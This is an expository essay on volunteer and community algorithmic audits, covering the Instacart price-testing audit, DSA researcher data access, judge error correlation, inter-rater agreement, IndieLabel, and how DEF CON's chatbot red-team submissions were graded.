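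Binns and colleagues drew inspiration from OpenSCHUFA, a German campaign that AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany launched in 2018. SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit bureau, and its scores can affect whether someone gets a loan or a flat. The organisers asked people to request their free SCHUFA record and upload a copy. SCHUFA sent the records on paper, so volunteers had to scan or photograph them before anyone could analyse them.

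Journalists at *Spiegel Online* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed records from a few thousand people. They found that SCHUFA had rated some people as a higher risk even though it held no negative information about them, such as unpaid debts. Different versions of the score could also give the same person noticeably different ratings.

Like other volunteer samples, these records could show that such ratings occurred but not how common they were. The campaign also did not recover SCHUFA's scoring formula, which a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the company to keep secret. A formula with many inputs is very hard to work out from a few thousand scores, especially if the records do not show every input.

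### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

People can demand their own data without giving a reason, but researchers cannot use that right to demand anyone else's. In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a separate right to data, but only from the largest online services. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission can designate a platform or search engine as one of these if 10% of the EU's population use it each month. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026. Article 40 does not cover credit bureaus or employers' screening tools, however much harm they do.

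Researchers apply for public data under Article 40(12). *Researchers' access to data*, by the Romanian regulator ANCOM, explains that they can belong to a non-profit organisation, which makes this the more realistic option for a community group. According to Snurblog, a blog by the media researcher Axel Bruns, X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Some of the tracking behind such figures relies on researchers who choose to report their outcomes, so it may overstate refusals.

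Article 40(4) covers non-public data and is much more demanding. Applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, meet strict data security requirements and study "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. They must apply separately for each platform. A national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator assesses the application, and the coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision. For most large platforms that country is Ireland.

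In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they were refused TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team, from two Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received the refusal on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven counts. Among other things, it had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods requested or shown that the data would be secure.

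Goanta and Iamnitchi's application had not even proved that they were eligible, although they worked full-time at universities, because some documents were in the wrong language. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, but the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, made the decision, and its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says it accepts documents only in English or Irish. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this, partly because they applied before regulators had published their guidance. They now describe the process as "an institutional application with a researcher's face", which needs a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

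The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. They had not approved any by mid-September, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Article 40(4) had therefore not yet produced data for any audit almost a year after the portal opened.

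Enforcement has gone further on public data. The Commission has opened several proceedings and accepted binding commitments from AliExpress. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so the Commission could impose much larger ones.

Even successful applicants have the further difficulty of specifying non-public data that they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller described those published so far as superficial. Subject access requests could help, because a platform's reply shows some of the fields, categories and scores it keeps about a person. Researchers could use the replies to a few volunteers to work out what to request on a larger scale.

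## Collecting and checking volunteers' data

Screenshots are an easy way for volunteers to collect data, but volunteers can easily take the wrong ones. An auditor who doesn't notice may mistake a volunteer's error for a fault in the system. In a 2025 audit of the grocery platform Instacart, the organisers had to discard more than half of what volunteers sent, but the rest was still enough to prove their main claim.

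### The Instacart audit

Instacart lets people order from supermarkets for delivery or pick-up. In 2022 it bought Eversight, a company whose software runs price experiments. Three US organisations wanted to know whether Instacart was offering different customers different prices for the same goods: the product-testing and consumer advocacy group Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, and the non-profit news organisation More Perfect Union. They recruited volunteers through social media, among More Perfect Union's members, and by emailing Consumer Reports members who had taken part in earlier research.

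The researchers ran five tests in September 2025, each at a single store. Three of the stores were Safeways and two were Targets. Four of the tests took place on hour-long video calls, in which researchers told volunteers which store to select and helped them add the same 18 to 20 products to their baskets. Nobody bought anything. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices, uploaded them and filled in a short survey.

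This procedure ruled out several innocent explanations for a price difference. Prices change over time and vary between branches, so all volunteers checked the same branch at the same time. Delivery might also affect prices, so they chose in-store pick-up, except at Target, where they entered the store's own address for delivery.

For the fifth test, volunteers met in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C., and shopped on their own phones and other devices. They still saw several different totals for the same basket, so differences in location could not be the reason. Groundwork Collaborative describes the results as indistinguishable from those of the video calls, but the analysis included only 14 people from this test, too few to detect a small difference.

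### The discarded submissions

The researchers could use the records of 193 of the 437 people who submitted data, or 44%. Some volunteers were unwilling to create an Instacart account or had trouble with the shopping, the screenshots or the upload. Others could not find a product in the app or sent screenshots with items missing. Some recorded the wrong size (an 18-ounce box of Cheerios instead of 8.9 ounces), the wrong quantity (two boxes of pasta instead of one) or the wrong store (a Target in Minneapolis instead of Saint Paul).

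The researchers confirmed the store and products in up to eight screenshots per person before entering any prices. A wrong product size or store would look like the price difference the auditors hoped to find, whereas a missing screenshot would only make the sample smaller.

The results are some evidence that this worked. Shoppers fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for each item. At the Target in Saint Paul, seven groups covered all but 3% of shoppers. Careless mistakes would mostly have produced odd totals that only one person saw, and were very unlikely to give several strangers the same 20 prices.

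An organiser who expects similar losses and wants 40 usable records has to recruit about 90 people. Some of these losses are avoidable. Almost all the submissions contained some relevant prices, so the researchers could have used many of the incomplete ones to compare individual items. Checking screenshots before volunteers leave the call would save more submissions.

News reports often use the total number of participants rather than the number analysed. CBS News reported that all 437 participants were exposed to price experiments, although the researchers had analysed fewer than half of them.

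### What the baskets showed

Across the five tests, 74% of items had more than one price, and some had as many as five. A dozen eggs at one Safeway cost from $3.99 to $4.79. For items with more than one price, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest. Basket totals varied less, by about 7% on average, because some items had a single price and high and low prices partly cancelled out. One shopper with the cheapest basket, for example, saw the highest price for peanut butter and carrots.

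In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar price variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. The researchers kept this test out of their main figures. It confirms that the pattern was not confined to Safeway and Target, but it can't rule out price testing at the other retailers, which may have been testing prices on different products.

The volunteers were not typical Americans. They were comfortable with video calls, and many already belonged to a consumer organisation. This does not weaken the central claim, because two people seeing different prices for the same eggs is enough to prove it.

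Even the share of shoppers in each price group might hold for Instacart's other customers. Instacart says it assigned customers to the groups at random. If so, joining the audit was unrelated to the prices a person saw, and the correlation ρ in Meng's identity would be close to zero. The 74% can't be generalized in the same way, because the researchers chose the two shopping lists and five stores themselves. The share across everything Instacart sells could be quite different.

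The researchers also checked whether Instacart set prices based on who the shopper was. Age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart did not meaningfully predict prices. The economist Brian Albrecht (2025) therefore argues in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination* that the evidence points to ordinary randomised experiments. That is the most natural reading, but the check was weak. Each online test had about 45 usable records, and the researchers did not collect shopping history for the Safeway tests, so they could have missed a modest effect.

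*Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a later presentation of the audit, overstates one of the audit's findings. It lists among the main findings that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price, but Groundwork Collaborative gives that figure only for the Safeway in Seattle. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart. Gardner and Gedye also use the 92% to rebut Instacart's statement that most customers see the standard price, but both can be true because the standard price need not be the lowest.

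### The $1,200 figure

The audit's most quoted number is an annual cost of $1,200. Instacart estimates that a household of four spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year, and 7% of that is about $1,220.

But the 7% is the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets in a test. A household would pay $1,200 more than another over a year only if it always saw the most expensive basket and the other always saw the cheapest. Groundwork Collaborative is right to call the amount a possible "cost swing", but it also writes that exposure to average fluctuations would cost a household an extra $1,200, which does not follow.

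The published shares for North Canton suggest that the average shopper saw a total of roughly $86.10, about 2% above the lowest total. About 63% saw $84.43 or $84.81, 21% saw $87.91, 13% saw $90.47, and nearly all the rest probably saw $84.92. The 2% difference would add up to around $340 over a year. It was probably larger in Seattle, where only 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total.

Even $340 assumes that everyone would have paid the lowest price without the experiments. Instacart says the tests raised some prices and lowered others. The auditors did not report prices from before the tests, so they can't say whether the experiments cost shoppers anything on average. Albrecht argues that shoppers benefit when prices vary randomly around the same average, because they can buy more of an item when it is cheap and less when it is expensive. That depends on the average staying the same and on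 people adjusting what they buy. The audit tested neither, since everyone had to fill the same basket.

Instacart called the projection "statistically indefensible" and objected that the auditors had extrapolated from short tests of one unusual basket to a whole year. The objection about time is sound. It is harder to judge whether the basket was unusual, but the lists were mostly branded packaged food, with little fresh produce and no meat except sliced turkey. Instacart still ended the experiments on 22 December 2025, under pressure from customers and politicians.

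Another difficulty with using the gap between extremes is that it tends to grow with the number of shoppers. If 8% of shoppers see the lowest total, as in Seattle, a test with 10 shoppers has a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of missing that group. With 40 shoppers, the chance is about 4%. The larger test would usually show a wider gap even though Instacart's prices were the same. The gap stops growing only once the auditor has found every price group.

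In North Canton, the average difference between two randomly chosen shoppers is about $2.10, or 2.5% of the basket. More shoppers would make this estimate more precise without pushing it upwards.

### Training, protocols and known answers

Citizen science, in which members of the public collect or classify data for research, has long faced the same doubts about volunteers. According to a survey cited in *How Do Young Community and Citizen Science Volunteers Support Scientific Research*, the most common safeguard is for experts to review what volunteers send in. But experts have limited time, so projects also try to prevent errors and to detect them automatically.

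A little more training can make volunteers' data more consistent. *Marine Citizen Science and the Conservation of Mediterranean Corals* compares scientists' and volunteers' estimates of the share of damaged corals at a site. Estimates from volunteers with one day of training varied a good deal, and some were only half as high as the scientists'. Volunteers with two days of training were nearly as consistent as the scientists. The groups' average estimates did not differ significantly, so the second day mainly reduced the scatter. That scatter is acceptable if an auditor plans to average many reports, but not if the auditor intends to act on a single volunteer's report.

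A fixed protocol makes volunteers' records comparable by having everyone do the same thing in the same order, but any mistake in the instructions then affects everyone's records. If the researchers in the Instacart audit had read out the wrong store address, dozens of volunteers would have recorded matching but incorrect data. Testing the protocol on a few people first and comparing their records with the researchers' own catches most such mistakes.

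Organisers can check how reliable each volunteer is by mixing in items whose answers they already know. Space Warps does this with pictures of galaxies, in which volunteers look for gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of another galaxy behind them). *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 769 volunteers made 150,000 classifications in two months, grading each picture as a definite, probable or possible lens, or as no lens. Early on, volunteers saw some of 48 training pictures, which looked like all the others until they had answered. A message then explained the picture's features and how researchers had graded it.

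The project uses pictures that researchers have already graded to measure how each volunteer tends to answer, and weights the volunteer's other answers accordingly. Suppose one volunteer says "lens" for 80% of real lenses and 40% of other pictures. A "lens" answer from this person doubles the odds that the picture shows one (0.8/0.4). If another volunteer also recognises 80% of real lenses but says "lens" for only 5% of other pictures, their "lens" answer multiplies the odds by 16. An answer from someone who says "lens" every time leaves the odds unchanged.

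Holloway and colleagues found that one researcher's grade was worth about 1.9 volunteers' grades. But the researchers often disagreed about borderline pictures, and the "known" answers were only their consensus. An auditor has firmer answers to questions such as whether a screenshot shows the right box of cereal. When the question is whether a post is hateful, a volunteer who disagrees with the expected answer may not be wrong.

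### The arithmetic of majority voting

Several people can also judge the same item, with the majority view accepted. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. With three judges, the majority is right about 90% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). With five judges, the majority is right 94% of the time.

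The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if judges are each right more than half the time and err independently, the accuracy of their majority vote on a yes-or-no question rises towards certainty as the group grows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. If independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three judges and 32% with five, so adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

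Independence is the harder condition to meet, because some items mislead almost everyone. If 10% of screenshots mislead every judge, perhaps because the packaging of two sizes looks identical, and each judge is right on 89% of the rest, each judge is still right about 80% of the time overall. But three judges together now reach only 87% accuracy, five reach 89%, and no number of judges can exceed 90%.

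Language models, which some auditors now use to label large collections of outputs, often make the same errors as one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In one set of 1,000 pairs, the models' majority vote was right 72% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for copied tests, the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Giving more weight to the better models barely helped, since weighting can't remove an error that all of them share.

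The models Kohli tested are no longer the newest, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models with downloadable weights, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. An auditor who wants a second opinion on a model's labels will learn more from a person than from another model.

### Volunteers compared with experts

Snapshot Serengeti is one of the best tests of how well combined human judgements work. Automatic cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park took over a million pictures of wildlife, and more than 28,000 untrained volunteers identified the animals. In *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) compared the volunteers' most popular answer with the experts' consensus for 3,829 randomly chosen pictures. The two matched for 97.9%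 of the pictures, while individual experts matched the consensus 96.6% of the time.

A single volunteer identified the species correctly about 85% of the time, five volunteers together about 90%, and ten about 95%. If errors had been independent, five volunteers would have reached at least 97%. They did worse because people confused the same similar-looking species. The combined answers were right for every giraffe but for only 70% of jackals and 50% of aardwolves, and for some very rare animals even 30 volunteers did not help much.

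Disagreement among the volunteers was a good predictor of errors. When most of them chose the same animal, the answer was almost always right, but for the pictures that divided them most it was right only 71% of the time. Experts can therefore concentrate on the disputed items, but they should also check a random sample of the others, because volunteers who share a misconception will agree with each other. In Kohli's study, the nine models were wrong on 9% of the items on which they all agreed.

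Volunteers can also have high overall accuracy while missing many of the cases a project is looking for. Varela-Jaramillo, Winkelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images*, had 20 or 30 volunteers look at each aerial picture and compared the results with experts' answers for 4,345 pictures. Across three rounds, volunteers and experts agreed on 97% to 98% of pictures about whether an iguana was present. But only about 10% of the pictures contained one, so volunteers who never reported an iguana would have scored about 90%. On the pictures with iguanas, the volunteers were right 68%, 94% and 70% of the time in the three rounds.

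Auditors looking for a rare harm face the same problem. They should report the share of harmful cases that volunteers missed separately from the share of harmless cases that volunteers flagged by mistake.

Varela-Jaramillo and colleagues got better results than with majority voting by counting an iguana as present if at least five volunteers had marked one, probably because only a few people could spot the animals in blurred pictures. They chose this threshold using the same pictures on which they measured its accuracy, so it may do slightly worse on new ones. A low threshold suits a search for harms as long as someone checks the extra false alarms.

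### False and coordinated submissions

People may also submit false records on purpose. Campaigners might exaggerate a harm, supporters of the company might send in clean records to dilute it, and people paid per submission might invent records. A small group can have a large effect. If 40 of 200 genuine volunteers report a harm, the rate is 20%. Adding 20 false reports raises it to 60 out of 220, or 27%.

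Weighting volunteers' answers by skill works well against carelessness. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (2025) reports that the astronomy project Galaxy Zoo gives almost no weight to about 5% of its classifiers because their answers are so inconsistent, so it doesn't have to ban anyone. The method does little against an organised group, whose members can answer correctly on items with known answers and lie only about the company they care about.

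Organisers can look for the traces a group leaves, such as a burst of submissions within a few minutes, repeated files, or a handful of accounts that send far more than anyone else, but these signs can mislead. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) describes 189 pictures that received between 66 and 109 votes each, when the project was aiming for about 40. The team ruled out duplicate uploads and repeated entries, and concluded that the likely cause was a bug in the website. It dismissed automated voting because most of the votes came from logged-in users, which makes bots less likely but doesn't rule them out, since a program can also log in.

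Requiring everyone to register also has drawbacks. When Varela-Jaramillo and colleagues left out anonymous volunteers, accuracy on the pictures with iguanas fell by 9% in the first round. In an audit, an employee or a driver may be able to take part only anonymously.

A newer worry is that volunteers may hand their tasks to a language model. In *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse*, Burgess and Blickhan (2026) report that very few of more than 1,400 survey respondents said they had used AI to complete tasks on Zooniverse, the platform that hosts many of these projects. People who do so may be reluctant to admit it. If many volunteers relied on similar models, ten matching answers could provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

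The best protection against forged data is evidence that someone else can reproduce. A forged screenshot in the Instacart audit would have stood out unless its prices matched those of other shoppers in the same test. Live sessions also make fraud harder, because an outsider who doesn't know the store or the shopping list in advance has little time to prepare a forgery. When each person sees something different, as on a social media feed, auditors can try to reproduce the most important reports with their own accounts.

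### Errors in the researchers' own work

Researchers make mistakes too, and theirs can affect every record. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an influential investigation of COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Using records for thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, it reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica also published its data, which became a standard resource for research on algorithmic fairness.

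Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in how ProPublica had built its main dataset. To measure how many people reoffended within two years, ProPublica had to be able to follow each person for two years. Its records ended around 1 April 2016, so it should have left out everyone scored after 1 April 2014. It left out the people in that group who had not reoffended but kept the 998 who had. The dataset therefore showed that 45.1% of people reoffended within two years, when the correct figure was about 36.2%.

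ProPublica's case for racial bias largely held up because it rested mainly on how often the score was wrong about people of each race. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the score had marked as high risk. The mistake added only people who did reoffend, so it could not change that rate. The false negative rate barely changed. Researchers who used the data to study how common reoffending was, or how often a high score proved correct, would have got misleading results.

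Dozens of volunteers reading the same screenshots would not have caught an error like this, because it arose after data collection. Publishing the data allowed an outsider to find it, but only after many researchers had used the files without noticing. A quicker check is to run invented records with a known answer through the same code. If ProPublica had created 10,000 imaginary defendants, 36% of whom reoffended within two years regardless of when they were scored, the code would have returned a rate well above 36%.

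Copying figures by hand introduces smaller errors. The researchers in the Instacart audit had to enter more than 3,400 sale prices from screenshots, and they do not describe a second person re-entering them. Rechecking a random sample takes little work. By the 3/n rule, an auditor who rechecks 300 random entries and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all entries are wrong.

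## Handling disagreement about what counts as harm

Majority votes and test questions with known answers treat dissenting answers as mistakes. That suits factual questions, but two careful people can disagree, both with good reasons, about whether a joke is demeaning or a picture misrepresents a culture. An auditor who applies these checks to such judgements may discard the evidence the audit was meant to find.

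### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same label to the same item. The raw percentage is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If two people each call 90% of outputs harmless, they will match on 82% of them even if both answer at random (0.9² + 0.1²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

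Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), paid annotators read transcripts of AI agents dealing with one another and judged whether an automated scorer had correctly labelled behaviour such as persuasion and coercion. Two annotators rating the same transcript agreed 76% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. Both usually accepted the scorer's label, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance.

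Agreement tends to be higher on more factual questions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.84 on whether a paid worker's exchange with a chatbot was about the task. Kappa was 0.71 on whether the exchange had given the worker usable help, which takes more judgement to decide. Only one human coder took part, so these figures don't measure how much people would disagree with each other.

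A low kappa does not show why judges disagree. *Inter-Agent Influence* examines 48 of the cases in which annotators rejected the scorer's label, and traces part of the problem to the instructions. The scorer had followed examples that were broader than the written definitions, while the annotators had followed the definitions. Clearer instructions can fix that, but not a disagreement between people who understand the question and see different things in the output.

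### How a majority can erase a group

In this invented example, ten people judge four comments about a minority group to which three of them belong.

| Comment | Group members who call it harmful (of 3) | Others who call it harmful (of 7) | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct insult | 3 | 7 | Harmful |
| A stereotype told as a joke | 3 | 1 | Harmless |
| A slur the group has reclaimed, used by a member | 0 | 6 | Harmful |
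| A neutral remark | 0 | 0 | Harmless |

The three members always agree with each other, yet the majority overrules them on half the comments. The majority misses a stereotype that all three recognise, and labels a word they use about themselves as harmful. Both the members and the majority judge half the comments harmful, so an audit that published only the overall rate would hide the conflict completely.

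Weighting judges by their accuracy makes things worse. Suppose an organiser treats the majority verdicts as the correct answers. Each member of the group then says "harmful" for one of the two comments the majority judged harmful and one of the two it judged harmless, so under the galaxy project's method their answers carry no information and get no weight. Recruiting more judges from the general public doesn't help, because the group remains a minority.

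Average agreement across all pairs of judges is 73%, and multi-rater kappa is about 0.47, but agreement among the three members alone is 100%. Calculating agreement within each group as well as overall can help an auditor avoid mistaking a difference between groups for carelessness.

Groups differ, on average, in what they consider toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Even so, many people in each group will disagree with most of its other members.

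### IndieLabel

A team led from Stanford University built IndieLabel, a tool that starts from one person's judgement instead of the majority's (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022, *End-User Audits*). It let people without technical training audit Perspective API, a widely used system that scored comments for toxicity. Publishers used the scores to label comments, reject them or send them to a human moderator.

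The user first rated about 20 comments on a 5-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments covered the whole range, with extra ones near the borderline. A model then learned, in about 30 seconds, to predict how the user would rate thousands of other comments. It used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from those of people who rate similarly. Here, those people were the individual annotators who had labelled the comments used to train Perspective API.

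Next the user picked a topic or made one from a list of words. A chart then showed the comments where the predicted ratings differed from the system's. The user could read those comments, select examples and add notes to make a report for the developer. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an audit of several topics took about half an hour.

IndieLabel started from each person's own judgments and identified where the system's output differed from them, so people could get a problem recorded without majority agreement. Most audits start from the system's output and check whether people object to it.

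In a trial, seventeen non-technical people working separately found problems that expert audits had already identified, and others that had received little attention. They reported that the system was too lenient on veiled forms of hate and too strict on slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. Stanford HAI adds that it was too strict on comments about sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault. This is decent evidence that ordinary users can find patterns, not only single cases, but the sample is too small to show how many users would share each complaint.

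The participants also disagreed with each other. Some thought that a slur for people with intellectual disabilities was a problem only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it gone from their community altogether. Collecting more labels would not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides want different rules. Michelle Lam, who led the work, argued that developers should know about such differences and decide explicitly which view the system will follow.

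### When the prediction is wrong

Users of IndieLabel rated only a tiny fraction of the comments themselves and a model predicted the rest, so an apparent disagreement with the system could be a prediction error. Suppose a user would disagree with the system's toxicity judgment on 100 of 1,000 comments, and the model predicts the user's judgment correctly 80% of the time. The tool will show 80 of the real disagreements, but it will also get 20% of the other 900 comments wrong and show 180 disagreements that don't exist. Only 31% of the 260 disagreements it shows will be real, and the user will seem to disagree with the system on 26% of comments rather than 10%.

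The predictions are probably worst for people with unusual views, because the training data contain few annotators like them. If no annotator belonged to the group that had reclaimed a slur, 20 ratings would give the model little chance of predicting what a member thinks of it.

Users can remove the false disagreements by rating every comment themselves before it goes into a report. They would still miss the 20 real disagreements that the tool never showed. Rating a random sample of the comments on which the tool predicted agreement would give a rough idea of how many disagreements it missed. Any percentage in the report should come from the user's own ratings.

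In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues announced a later public version of IndieLabel that sends users' reports to the public AI Vulnerability Database. Newer tools cover generative AI. WeAudit (2025) is a workflow and platform for auditing image generators, designed with both ordinary users and people who build AI products. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a tool for language models that records what each user was trying to do and whether the user thought it had worked. Because the tool keeps these accounts separate, a community can compare them by group or theme instead of averaging them into a single score.

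### Judging people against the researchers' answers

Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, studied how well ordinary people can assess government systems. They recruited 110 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and wrote short descriptions of 13 systems, including one that allocates housing funds and one that screens immigration applications for fraud. Each participant considered up to three systems, rated from 1 to 5 how risky a mistake would be, and chose from a list the groups that each system might harm.

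Some people gave higher ratings than others regardless of the system. Jackson and colleagues attribute about 37% of the variation in ratings to such differences between people, and only about 11% to the system under review. With just three or four raters per system, a ranking could therefore depend mostly on who rated which system. Organisers can avoid this by having the same people rate every system.

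In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one of the groups the researchers expected, and on average they named 52% of those groups. The researchers treated their own list as correct, although it was only their opinion. For a tool that evaluates teaching materials, they listed parents as the only group at risk. Only 30% of responses matched that answer, and participants who worried about pupils' race or disability instead were counted as having missed the danger.

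The team had also given that tool the lowest severity score, 1 out of 5. Participants gave it an average risk of 4.00, behind only immigration fraud detection and level with a drug safety system the team had scored 5. The participants may have misunderstood the description, or the team may have underestimated how much a bad judgement about teaching materials can harm a school. The scores alone cannot settle this, so an auditor who finds a gap this large should ask people for their reasons before deciding that either side is wrong.

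Jackson and colleagues found no significant link between risk ratings and gender, age, income or minority status. They conclude that participatory audits should focus on deliberation instead of demographic representation. Their sample is weak evidence for that conclusion. Five of the 130 original respondents were immigrants or refugees, so perhaps one of the 29 people who rated the immigration system was. Jackson and colleagues also put all minorities into one category, although a refugee and a disabled person may worry about quite different systems. Kumar and colleagues did find differences between groups, using a different task and more than a hundred times as many people.

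The participants had also watched a video about AI bias and seen sample answers from a fictional social worker, which may have steered them towards concerns about inequality. The paper acknowledges that they were standing in for residents and may have had no stake in the decisions. The study shows that people with a little preparation can give considered answers, but it provides much less evidence about what the people subject to these systems would object to.

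### Who may judge cultural harm

Public schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many of their teachers now use AI to prepare lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers from two elementary schools on Oʻahu. They showed the teachers real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples for ten-year-olds in Honolulu.

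Most of the teachers found the puzzle offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some in one workshop did not see it as biased. Teachers in that workshop also said they had never heard of the ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they were unlikely to notice that an AI-generated picture of one was wrong. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop said their own group would not use such outputs, but that new arrivals from the US mainland would do so "without thinking twice".

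A simple vote would have counted people who had never heard of the stamp as having an opinion about the picture. Auditors can avoid this by offering "I don't know enough to judge" as an answer and reporting it separately.

Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that the people most closely connected to a culture should have more say over whether an output misrepresents it. They propose levels of trust, with newcomers flagging outputs or checking facts and more experienced members reviewing the flags and handling questions of interpretation. When auditors disagree, the tool would record their reasons and show how others had judged similar cases. The researchers also warn against leaving all the work to marginalised members of the community. The system is still an untested design.

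It is hard to say who belongs at the top level. The teachers said that a traditional story or proverb can have several legitimate versions, so before trusting one they would want to know who had taught the person telling it. Teachers in one workshop objected to things they had read in Hawaiian-language newspapers, so writing in Hawaiian was not enough to earn their trust. The workshops also disagreed about who should run an auditing tool. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

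The study is good evidence that people within one community can disagree about cultural harm, partly because they differ in what they know. It is weak evidence of how many people hold each view, because the teachers volunteered and neither students nor cultural practitioners took part. Participants also spoke in open discussion, so the four people in the workshop where some saw no bias may have influenced one another.

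Giving some judges more weight is also open to abuse, because organisers could award the highest level to judges who give the answer they want. Organisers can guard against this by publishing the criteria and assigning the levels before anyone sees an output.

### Grading at public testing events

At public testing events, judges have to decide quickly what counts as harm, and they have to do so for many results. In 2023, 2,244 people tested chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The models came from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that participants had 50 minutes each and chose from 21 tasks, and that seven judges scored the results.

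The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that 2,702 of participants' 6,384 submissions were accepted, or 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match those totals.) Even if only one judge read each submission, each judge would have had about 900 to read, which leaves little time for second opinions.

People submitted only the conversations they believed had succeeded, so the 42% doesn't measure how often the chatbots failed. The figure also depends on who took part. The three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%.

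ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for legal misinformation. The chatbots may have been worse at maths than at law, but judges can also confirm a wrong sum much more easily than a wrong statement about the law.

The organisers made many tasks easier to grade by tying them to facts. Several kinds of misinformation had to be verifiable on Wikipedia. The stereotype task required participants to get the chatbot to make a factually incorrect statement based on a demographic assumption. Judges can agree fairly easily on whether a response meets this definition, but it excludes stereotypes that demean people without stating anything false. A summary of the organisers' final report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), says that biases are hard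 to define because they depend on context.

*Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the 2024 DEF CON event as more procedural than the 2023 contest and closer to a realistic evaluation of a model. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held an event with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped organise the 2023 contest. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) explains that the Singapore event concentrated on harms specific to different cultures because most earlier testing had a Western focus. Seven judges from one country would be badly placed to grade an event like that.

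*STAR* (2024) describes a slower way to grade. Its 225 paid testers produced 8,360 dialogues with a language model. Two annotators used a four-point scale to rate whether the model had broken a particular rule in each dialogue, and they wrote down their reasons. For rules about medical expertise, the annotators were medical professionals. Arbitrators then reviewed the dialogue and both sets of reasons. Volunteer audits can seldom have three people read every item, but they could reserve the arbitrator for items on which the first two disagree.

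### Choosing how to report a split

A majority verdict is appropriate for questions with a factual answer that all the judges can see equally well, such as whether a picture contains a person. It can also be appropriate when a group has agreed beforehand to make one decision together. In both cases, the auditor should publish the votes, since a verdict of six to four deserves less confidence than one of ten to none.

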